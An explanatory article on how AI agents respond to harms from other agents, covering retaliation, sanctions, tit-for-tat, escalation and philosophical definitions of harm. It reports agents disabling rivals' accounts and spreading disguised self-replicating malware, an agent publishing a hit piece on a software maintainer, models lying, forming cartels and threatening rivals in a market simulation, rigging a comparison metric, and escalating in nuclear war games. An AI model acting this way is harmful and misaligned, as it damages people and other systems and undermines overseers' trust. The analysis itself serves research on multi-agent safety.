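# Punishment and Sanctions Among AI Agents Without Escalating Retaliation

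## What does it mean for an AI agent to retaliate or to sanction?

AI agents are AI systems that act over time toward a goal, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Companies increasingly deploy them in the same markets, codebases and computer networks, where they interfere with and sometimes harm one another. People harmed in these ways may ignore it, protect themselves better, demand compensation, retaliate or go to the authorities. Researchers who study punishment among AI agents want to know which of these responses suit software, and how to discourage violations without starting a cycle of retaliation.

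Two seller agents, A and B, trade on the same online marketplace for different owners. One day B earns 20 less than it otherwise would have. This could happen because A offered a better price and some of B's customers switched to A, or because A disabled B's account and B could not sell for some hours. B loses 20 either way, so a program that monitored only B's balance could not tell the two cases apart.

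Both versions involve a harm, meaning an event that leaves someone worse off than under a stated baseline (here, an ordinary day's sales). Most people would see a wrong only in version two. Marketplaces protect a seller's access to its own account but not its hold on its customers. A protected claim, such as the claim to account access, is a right. A harm that violates a right is a wrongful harm, and any other harm is a neutral harm, or mere loss. The two are often harder to tell apart than they are here.

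### Whom an agent acts for

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) reserves "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems and uses "principal" for whoever the agent acts for, which may be one person, a group or some other entity. A's principal is one shop owner and B's is another.

Much of AI safety research concerns alignment, roughly the problem of getting an AI system to do what its principal wants. Even if both sellers were aligned in this sense, A would still want the same customer as B, because A's owner does. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest, which serves the user at the expense of the restaurants and other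 diners.

But the sellers' interests overlap. Both gain from a marketplace that customers trust, and both lose if they keep sabotaging each other. Game theorists call this situation mixed-motive because the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed. Nearly all real dealings between agents are mixed-motive, so a good response can preserve benefits that both sides share.

Agents can come into conflict even when they have the same owner. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents that represent different business units of one organisation and have to compromise over a shared deadline, perhaps in a way that burdens one unit more than the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a starker case. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate one program, but gave each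 copy a different target programming language and did not tell them about one another. The initial clash came entirely from these instructions, but with every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to find and kill competing processes, which is version two of the sellers' case on a real computer.

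### Five responses to a loss

B, or the marketplace around it, has five kinds of response available.

| Response | In the two-seller case | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | B absorbs the loss and goes on trading | Avoiding the cost of a dispute |
| Self-protection | B cuts its own price, or secures its account | Prevention |
| Demanding compensation | B asks A's owner for 20 | Repair |
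| Retaliation | B disables A's account in return | Deterrence, often with blame |
| Rule-based sanction | The marketplace fines A under a published rule against tampering | Deterrence, and public blame for the violation |

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, an online essay, uses the legal distinction between two measures of repair: restitution, which applies when one party has gained at another's expense, and damages, which apply when one party has caused another a loss. If the lockout brought A only 15, because some customers gave up and bought nothing, restitution would be 15 and damages for the full loss would be 20.

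Retaliation and sanction are easy to confuse because the same act, such as locking a seller out of its account for a day, can be either. Retaliation is harm that an injured party returns on its own judgement. A sanction is a cost that someone imposes under a known rule because the target broke that rule. In version one, B can retaliate simply because it suffered a loss, but the marketplace has nothing to sanction unless it forbids low prices.

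Something close to retaliation in version one has already happened. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The project requires a human who understands the code to stand behind every new contribution. In February 2026 an autonomous agent submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed it under that policy. The agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh interprets the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent had lost something, but only because the project applied a rule it was entitled to apply. The agent later apologised. When Shambaugh wrote his account, he did not know who owned the agent, so he had no obvious principal to complain to.

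An AI agent can retaliate without being angry. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, note that even a bacterium can follow a strategy, because its behaviour can depend on what the organisms around it do. Here, an agent retaliates if it harms those who harmed it and would otherwise have left them alone. Blame doesn't require feeling either, since onlookers can tell from a published rule and a recorded violation that the act was not allowed.

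People disagree about whether deterrence should be an aim at all. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in holding that one should look for ways to repair the harm and stop it from recurring, never for ways to hurt the wrongdoer. Making the wrongdoer pay for the repair then deters others as a by-product. A commenter on the essay replied that some harms are beyond repair and that some offenders rarely get caught. The sellers example supports this objection, since A keeps 130 if it locks out rivals ten times, gains 15 each time, and pays 20 in compensation the one time it is caught. To reconcile the two views, another commenter suggested searching for prevention first and accepting a response that hurts the offender only where nothing gentler will prevent a repeat. That seems right, and it keeps the essay's main point that the offender's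 suffering is a drawback of the response and never the goal.

In practice the categories overlap. In Anthropic's translation experiment, an agent that locked the others out protected its own work and attacked theirs with a single command. Anthropic sorted the endings into force, passivity (all but one agent give up), truce and no settlement, over 120 runs for each model. With Mythos 5, one of its more capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching a truce, so greater capability did not simply bring peace. None of the four endings is a sanction, because a sanction requires a rule that both sides know and someone to apply it. Many of the agents that reached a truce seem to have noticed that these were missing, since they asked for a human to step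 in.

### Why the threat of a response can keep the peace

The standard model here is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each seller either cooperates by leaving the other's account alone or defects by disrupting it. The payoffs below are those Axelrod and Hamilton used, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

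If the sellers meet once, A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. In theory, playing a known number of rounds does not help. Both will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

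Matters change when neither side knows which round is the last. Let *w* be the probability that the two will meet again after any given round. Game theorists call this the shadow of the future. Now let B play tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and afterwards does whatever the other player did in the round before. With *w* at 0.9, A can expect ten rounds, and its options look like this:

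- Always cooperate: 3 per round, for a total of 30.
- Always defect: 5 once and then 1 per round, for a total of 14.
- Alternate between defecting and cooperating: 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of about 26.

Cooperation gives A the highest payoff, even if A does not care about B at all. In general, if *w* is the chance of meeting again, steady cooperation yields 3/(1 − *w*). Constant defection yields 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which is no better if *w* is at least 1/2. Alternation yields 5/(1 − *w*²), which is no better if *w* is at least 2/3. Axelrod and Hamilton prove that no other alternatives need checking, because tit for tat depends only on the other player's last move, so any best reply to it must settle into one of these patterns. With these payoffs, no strategy can beat cooperating with a tit-for-tat player when *w* is at least 2/3.

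The threat does the work in this calculation. Against a B that cooperates no matter what, A would defect every time and collect 50.

The threat works only if A believes B will carry it out. A may doubt this because, once A has defected, retaliating can't undo B's loss and may only make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out that if one tit-for-tat player defects against another in a single round, the injured player would do better not to retaliate. Software may be able to make more credible threats than people can, since a designer can fix an agent's rule in advance and even let other programs read it. The philosopher Peter Danielson has built players of this sort.

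Tit for tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran. It beat 13 other entries and a random player in the first, and a field of 62 entries in the second, many submitted by people who had studied the earlier results. Axelrod and Hamilton credit three features: it never defects first, it answers a defection, and it forgives after answering once. But in a close replication about twenty years later, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a strategy's success depends on which others are in the field. Constant defection on both sides is also stable. The evidence still supports the more modest conclusion that the prospect of a response can sustain cooperation.

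It can do so only if B can recognise who defected and expects to meet them again. People usually rely on faces, names and fixed addresses for this. Agents may have none of these, as the matplotlib incident showed, and Anthropic observes that they enter a market without a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to.

A sanction avoids part of this difficulty by changing the payoffs directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes rules and penalties that make compliance each agent's best choice, whatever the others do and whatever it wants. In the sellers' game, a guaranteed fine of more than 2 for each defection is enough. Defecting against a cooperator then brings less than 3, and defecting against a defector brings less than 0. Cooperation is therefore the better choice even in a single meeting, and B doesn't need to remember past defections or retaliate for them. However, someone has to detect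 the violation and collect the fine.

Another limitation of the game, and an important one for the sellers, is that it counts any move that gains at the partner's expense as "defection". Price setting between two firms is a textbook prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means offering a discount. A seller that plays tit for tat with its prices therefore punishes version one, and customers pay higher prices as a result. Agents fall into this pattern readily. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight profit-seeking agents, those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one matched each other's public prices exactly. The theory explains how a response can enforce a pattern of behaviour, but someone still has to decide which patterns should be enforced.

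### Between exploitation and feud

An agent that never responds is easy to exploit. But if it responds to everything, it will treat a rival's discount as an attack, and two such agents can keep retaliating against each other long after a single mistake. Designers need a policy between these extremes, and attempts to fix one fault can produce the other.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes what happened after Anthropic trained its model Claude to resist adversarial agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market where models compete, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic blamed this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.8, that had neither. With both gone, it is hard to say how much of the aggression came from the training to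 resist adversaries. But it is the failure one would expect if an agent learns to guard against exploitation without learning what counts as exploitation.

Part of the answer may lie outside the agents, in the institutions that govern them. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, focuses on sanctions because they give rules consequences, but it denies that societies of agents simply need more punishment. It calls for institutions that make sanctions intelligible, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and for tests of whether punishment cascades and whether relations recover afterwards. A marketplace with such institutions would change what B gives up by showing restraint. If B lost customers to a cheaper rival, it could respond only by reconsidering its prices, and if its account were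 disabled, it could report this without having to disable another agent's account in return.

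## How does one harm turn into a cycle of retaliation?

Two tit-for-tat players that never make mistakes keep cooperating, so neither has to retaliate. But an agent on a real computer can harm another by accident. For example, agent A may write a script to restart its own stalled processes, and the script may also shut down agent B's. The outcome then depends on whether B mistakes the accident for an attack, whether it retaliates, and how severely.

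### The echo of a single mistake

Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, call an action an implementation error when it differs from what the actor intended and both sides can see afterwards what happened. One of their examples is the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy during the Kosovo war, which killed three people and which the United States blamed on an outdated map.

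Suppose A and B both play tit for tat with the payoffs from the earlier table. In round 2, B means to cooperate but defects by accident.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects by mistake | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |

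In round 3, A copies B's defection while B copies A's cooperation. In round 4 they swap places, and they keep alternating for as long as they play. Each now averages 2.5 per round, instead of the 3 that steady cooperation would have brought. This happens even if both players know that the original defection was a mistake, because tit for tat depends only on the other player's last move. A player using tit for tat retaliates only once for each defection, but the cycle continues because the other player treats each retaliation as a new defection.

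A second error makes things worse by leaving both agents defecting in every round. Suppose that in round 7 A defects, as the pattern requires, and B again tries to cooperate and fails. Both have now defected in the same round, so both defect in round 8 and every round after that, earning 1 each per round.

How soon this happens depends on the error rate. If each attempt to cooperate fails 1% of the time, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, because both players try to cooperate in every round. While they alternate, only one player tries to cooperate in each round, so the second error takes about 100 more rounds. Two agents that interact once a minute would go from full cooperation to permanent conflict in about two and a half hours.

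Herrera and Kydd focus on the error in which a player tries to cooperate but defects by mistake, because it does the most damage. The opposite error, in which a player tries to defect but cooperates, can restore cooperation. If both errors are equally likely, the players move in and out of conflict and average 2.25 each in the long run, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

Software agents may do worse than the players in the table, who move at the same time. Agents on a shared computer often take turns, each having seen what the other just did. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) shows that the order of moves strongly affects the outcome. Suppose two tit-for-tat players take turns and B defects by mistake. A sees this and defects, B sees that and defects too, and neither ever gets a cooperative move to copy. A single error therefore brings both players down to 1 each.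 Some rules can stop this retaliation, but Neill found that a rule that recovers under one order of moves can cycle indefinitely under the other.

Accidental harms can start cycles of retaliation among people too. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that random errors lowered people's cooperation when their partner played strict tit for tat. They give the example of someone who fails to answer an email because the local network is down. Agents that communicate over networks will often face the same problem, because a partner that has lost its connection looks just like one that refuses to cooperate. The target of a legitimate sanction may also retaliate against whoever imposed it.

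### When each reply is larger than the last

Tit for tat keeps the harm constant. If each side returns some multiple *g* of the harm it felt, one unit of harm becomes *g*ⁿ after *n* exchanges, so the harm grows when *g* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

| Exchanges | Harm if each side returns 1.4 times what it felt | Harm if each side returns 0.7 times what it felt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
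| 2 | 1.96 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 7.53 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 14.76 | 0.06 |

If each harm is 1.4 times the previous one, the total harm to both sides, including the first harm, is about 49 units after eight exchanges. If each is 0.7 times the previous one, the total never reaches 3.4 units, however long the exchange continues.

One restrained party can calm a dispute with a party that overreacts. If A returns 1.4 times the harm it suffers and B returns 0.7 times, each pair of replies multiplies the harm by 0.98, so the harm slowly shrinks. To offset A's multiple of 1.4, B must return less than about 0.71 times the harm it suffers.

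People can escalate an exchange even when they are trying to be fair, not vindictive. In 2003, Shergill, Bays and colleagues reported an example in *Two Eyes for an Eye*. They tested six pairs of volunteers, each person resting a left index finger under a small lever. A motor pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a letter. That person then pressed on the partner's finger, and the two took turns, each instructed to use the same force they had just felt. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn, a multiple of about 1.4. After eight turns it had grown by 3.2 newtons, nearly thirteen times the starting force.

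To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested twelve more people on their own. A motor pressed on each volunteer's left index finger, and the volunteer tried to reproduce the force by pressing on the same finger with the right hand. The volunteers consistently pressed too hard, but they came much closer when they used a joystick to control the motor. The likely explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and weakens them. Shergill and colleagues estimate that a force feels only about half as strong to the person producing it. So when two children each insist that the other hit harder, both may be honestly reporting what they felt.

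This growth doesn't continue forever. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) started pairs at forces between 2 and 10 newtons. They had first found that people using one finger press too hard when copying a force below about 2 newtons, and too softly when copying a higher one. Pairs separated by a curtain therefore settled at a steady force, between 2 and 3 newtons in one sample pair. When pairs sat face to face, 22 of the 30 people pressed much too softly and the force quickly faded. Either both members of a pair did this or neither did, which suggests that one person's restraint encourages the other's. The 38% figure therefore describes how a light exchange begins, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate it to a serious fight.

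Careless accounting could have the same effect on software agents, even though there is no reason to think that an agent perceives its own actions as weaker than they are. In the lockout example, A gained 15 from an act that cost B 20. Suppose each seller measures the harm it suffers by its own losses and the harm it inflicts by its own gains. B has lost 20, so it keeps A out of its account until B has gained 20, which costs A about 27. A then gets even the same way, which costs B about 36. Each seller wants only to break even, but each loss is 4/3 the size of the one before, so a loss of 20 would grow to about 200 after eight exchanges.

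People also react more strongly to bad treatment than to good. Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate* describes University of Chicago research in which people retaliated against selfishness more than they rewarded generosity, even when the other person only seemed selfish. If agents behave similarly, a favour will not cancel an injury of the same size.

Another problem is that copies of a single model tend to react alike. Anthropic found this in several settings. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, its agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which left them much worse off. In another experiment, agents that had to share a job queue with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, flooded it with automated requests 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. None of the agents in the queue was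 retaliating. But if one copy overreacts to a harm, an opponent that is also a copy probably will too, leaving no calmer party that might have de-escalated the exchange.

### Taking a competitor for an enemy

An agent can echo or amplify a harm without forming any opinion about why the other side acted. If it does form an opinion, it can mistake an accident or a clash of tasks for a deliberate attack, an error psychologists call hostile attribution.

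The best evidence of such a cycle among AI agents comes from an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible translation tasks. Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in a real deployment. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the Python program they had to convert was on a fourth. The program could end up in only one language, so an agent that installed its own version undid the others' work, whether or not it knew they were there. Each run lasted four hours.

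When their work vanished, the agents assumed deliberate obstruction, although a technical fault, an automatic reset, or a colleague with different instructions could also have been the cause. Their countermeasures grew more aggressive, escalating to self-replicating malware. Some agents disguised their malicious code as another agent's. This could spread the conflict, because a deceived victim may retaliate against an agent that did nothing to it.

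The models differed in both how they settled and how quickly. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unresolved after four hours. Nearly all Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic counted only if all three agents agreed to it.

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, but the lockout was then undone and the three agreed to a truce. The agents could see the drawbacks of force. One Mythos Preview agent described a lockout in its reasoning as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable.

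Many of the truces came after the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then left written apologies, removed their malicious code and explained the clash. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had behaved badly itself. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worse partly because they kept failing to consider what the others were trying to achieve. That is plausible, although the models differ in many other ways. Telling the agents about the conflicting instructions from the start would test this explanation more directly.

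Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner keep the program. In one case, the agent assigned to Rust, a programming language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself in its reasoning not to be seen "metric shopping". The losers conceded gracefully, which ended the conflict but meant that two agents gave up the tasks their users had set them.

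Hostile attribution may also explain why an agent accused Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, of prejudice when he applied a general policy. In a report on how models from six developers misbehave in simulations, Anthropic (2026) describes the incident as a real-world warning sign.

Agents can also learn suspicion in one setting and carry it into another. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four language models play a series of games that began with very short prisoner's dilemmas, which reward defection. After each game, a more capable model wrote up the strategic lessons, and the players received these with their next instructions. In the last game, which ran for ten rounds, players could contribute to a common pot and pay to punish one another. Agents that had played the whole series averaged 153.6 in this game, while agents that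 had played no earlier games averaged 211.7.

Madmoun and Lahlou blame "learned pessimism", which they found in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full series. One agent, for example, decided to defect in the first round because it had learned from earlier games to expect mutual defection. Its partners then had a real defection to retaliate against. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with bland advice, such as to consider the options carefully, learned pessimism fell below 5% and earnings rose to 251.1. So the written lessons caused the harm, not the games themselves. However, they report a cooperation rate of zero with both kinds of advice, so it is unclear what the agents given bland advice did differently to earn more.

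One remedy for mistaken suspicion is to let agents talk. Madmoun and Lahlou tested this in a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a lone cooperator loses out. Allowing each player a one-word message raised cooperation among four different models from 0% to 96.7%. Messages helped less in the common-pot game, where a player can gain by letting others contribute. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 because agents that announced cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. Talking seems to help most when agents already want the same thing and only need to know that the others do too.

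### How readily do language models retaliate?

Models differ in how they respond to a defection, even under identical rules and instructions. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the sellers' game. Language models played one another and classic strategies such as tit for tat, giving written reasons for almost 32,000 moves. After each phase, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out.

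Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when the other players were hostile, and did very badly against them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving and would return to cooperation even after an opponent had exploited it, yet it did better than OpenAI's model when the two met. This is some evidence that an agent can forgive without losing out, but Claude 3 Haiku appeared in only one tournament.

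Payne and Alloui-Cros print one of Gemini's explanations that illustrates how a cycle sustains itself. Gemini was playing against generous tit for tat, which lets about one defection in ten go unpunished. Before its fourth move, Gemini noted that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once. It chose to defect, partly because the game might end soon and partly because the opponent seemed likely to defect too. But generous tit for tat always starts by cooperating and defects only in reply to a defection, so its two defections must have been responses to Gemini's own in rounds 1 and 2. Gemini had the complete record of both players' moves, but its explanation included only the opponent's.

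The models in those tournaments are now several generations old, and their successors may behave differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across providers and generations, and its title gives the main finding. The wording of the instructions also matters. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), another tournament against classic strategies, the experimenters piloted several prompts and kept the one that produced the most consistent play, because a prompt that praises defection, for instance, would probably bias the results. Retaliation also depends on the type of game, and language models have shown almost none in some public goods games.

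An apology alone is weak evidence that a conflict between agents is over. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could apologise and offer compensation. What the models did next sometimes matched what they said and sometimes didn't. The apologies in Anthropic's translation experiment were more convincing because the agents also removed their malicious code.

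### Threats in simulated crises

Defecting is the harshest move in the prisoner's dilemma, so the game cannot show how far a model would escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and choose from a ladder of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games in total. Each turn, both sides publicly announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do.

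Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Conflicts also moved faster when both sides had high credibility, although deterrence theory predicts more caution. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure.

These results seem to conflict with the argument that a credible threat keeps the peace. But Payne's games were a poor place to look for compromise, because every one produced a winner and a loser, and 86% ended in a knockout. In the sellers' game, cooperation brings both sides a steady 3, so each has something to protect. A better test for commercial agents would let both sides do well by backing down.

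Payne's simulation also gave the models many chances to misread each other. It drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders' misperceptions of their adversaries can produce a spiral of hostility from a harmless start. One model noticed that its opponent's actions didn't match its announcements. It considered two explanations, deliberate deception and poor impulse control, and concluded that "we should assume the former". The mismatch could also have been an accident. Payne had programmed the simulation to occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew when this happened, so its opponent couldn't tell an accident from a lie.

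Most past events faded from the models' memory as the game went on, but Payne kept major betrayals vivid to imitate human memory. An accident that looked like a major betrayal could therefore count against a model's opponent for the rest of the game, and some of the grudges in these games may be due as much to the simulation's design as to the models.

Deadlines greatly changed how the models performed. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Payne also reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This is roughly what we would expect from the shadow of the future, since restraint brings less benefit when the relationship is about to end. A developer who tests an agent only in open-ended situations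 could therefore badly overestimate its restraint.

Payne's games had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended strongly on how the scenario was presented.

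### Can agents resist exploitation without threatening others?

Developers can't solve all this by training agents to cooperate no matter what, as OpenAI's models showed in the 2025 tournaments. But Claude's threats against rivals in Vending Bench Arena suggest that training agents to stand up for themselves also has risks.

Anderson expects that more competitive training could lead to more extreme behaviour. Anderson also suggests that an agent under pressure to resist exploitation may become more attached to its current goal, which would make the agent harder for people to correct. Adding another model to detect and penalise threats may not help, because as long as threatening a rival benefits an agent, training will tend to favour agents that make threats the monitor misses.

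An agent may be able to resist exploitation without being hostile. Anthropic tested how well models cope with a liar by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might lie. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

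Anthropic also tested the opposite skill, listening to someone who disagrees with the group for good reason. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, while facts that only individual members knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models.

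Mythos 5 was therefore both the hardest model to fool and the most willing to accept an inconvenient truth. A general increase in suspicion could not have produced both results, and Anthropic warns that just making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. An agent needs to be able to judge whom to distrust, and about what. A seller with that ability could stop relying on A's messages after catching A in a lie, and keep trading normally with everyone else.

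## When is a harm also a wrong?

An agent that can judge whom to distrust still needs to know what counts as mistreatment, which it can't determine from the size of a loss. Philosophers and lawyers usually ask whether someone has suffered a harm and then, separately, whether anyone has wronged them.

### Worse off than what?

The most common starting point is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. In one version of the sellers' case, B would have earned 20 more if A had not cut its price, and in the other, if A had not disabled B's account, so A harmed B in both. This view also explains how a painless death can be a harm, since a person who dies in their sleep loses the good years they would have had.

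Whether A has harmed B depends on the baseline, though. Suppose B earned 100 yesterday and would have earned 120 today because of a holiday, but A's discount keeps it at 100. On the counterfactual account, B is 20 worse off. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) instead defends the view that an event harms someone only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. B is as well off as it was yesterday, so by that standard A has not harmed it.

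It may also be unclear what would have happened otherwise. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh of the London School of Economics argues that in most ordinary cases there is no truth about whether the victim would have been better off without the act. If A had not disabled B's account, A might have left B alone or flooded B's shop with fake orders. A marketplace can avoid this problem by comparing B's takings with B's average daily sales, but somebody could reasonably choose a different baseline.

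A well-known objection concerns failures to benefit. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that Batman harmed him by changing his mind. The philosopher Ben Bradley, who devised the example, thinks this is plainly false. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts that Batman harmed Robin, provided that Batman really would have handed over the clubs. Hanna argues that if the Joker harmed Robin, then Batman's change of mind harmed him too, because the Joker affected Robin only through that change of mind.

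Hanna thinks the harm is slight and that Batman may well have been entitled to cause it. In Hanna's view, people resist calling it a harm because they tend to reserve the word for acts they already consider wrong. Separating harm from wrongdoing is useful for designers of agents, whether or not Hanna is right about Batman. If "harm" already implies that someone behaved badly, an agent can't use the harm as evidence that they did.

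Pre-emption is a harder problem for the counterfactual account. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob loses the clubs whatever Alice does, so on this account Alice has not harmed him. An agent could exploit this by arguing that the process it shut down was about to crash anyway. Hanna replies that such an act can harm someone in one respect without making them worse off overall. This is true, but it may not satisfy the victim.

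Hanna does change the account for another kind of case, in which a man freely chokes someone whom he would otherwise have dismembered. Hanna argues that we should compare the choking with what would have happened if the man had not tried to hurt the victim at all. Without some such change, an agent could make an attack count as a benefit by being ready to carry out a worse one instead.

Philosophers are still proposing repairs to the counterfactual account. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* restricts the comparison to the alternatives relevant in the situation. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends another version of the account, but notes that pre-emption has led some people to suggest abandoning the notion of harm altogether.

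### Formal definitions and their defaults

Software needs something more exact. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed the first statistical definition of harm for use in automated decisions. It compares what an agent did with a default action that it could have taken instead. The harm is the average value of

max(0, welfare under the default action − actual welfare),

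where the average covers every way things might have gone under the default, given what actually happened. The maximum keeps benefits to some people from cancelling harms to others.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without it.

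| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | – | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | – | 0% | 10% |

An agent that only counts survivors has no reason to prefer either treatment. Doctors prefer treatment 1, and the definition explains why, since it assigns a harm of zero to treatment 1 and 0.1 to treatment 2. An agent that subtracts any positive multiple of the harm from its score will also choose treatment 1.

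Richens and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions, that for any score based only on actions and outcomes, some change in circumstances will make an agent following the score do needless harm. In one example, an assistant that manages a client's investments has learned to avoid variable returns. It never chooses a trade that is certain to add $10, and if it is cautious enough it cancels the investment instead, because it can't distinguish losses it causes from those the market causes.

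Richens and colleagues, however, leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition. In their examples, the choice often depends on whether someone has a duty to act. If a bystander with no duty of care walks past a dying patient, the default is no treatment, so the bystander has done no harm. But if clinical guidelines required a doctor to treat the same patient, the default is treatment, and failing to treat the patient is a harm.

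In the sellers' case, the amount of harm depends on which default action we choose. A's discount harms B by 20 if the default is that A keeps its old price, but by zero if the default is that A competes as the marketplace allows, because the discount is then the default action. The second choice makes the definition agree with most people's sense of who behaved badly, but only because it already assumes the marketplace's rules.

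Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Their test of causation handles pre-emption by letting some actual facts stay fixed while the act changes. Eve did not in fact steal Bob's clubs. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Alice had not stolen them either, Bob would still have them, so Alice's theft caused the loss.

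This default also depends on social expectations. In the United States a waiter can expect a tip, so on this definition a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same customer does no harm. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a virtue because it shows what people disagree about when they disagree about a harm.

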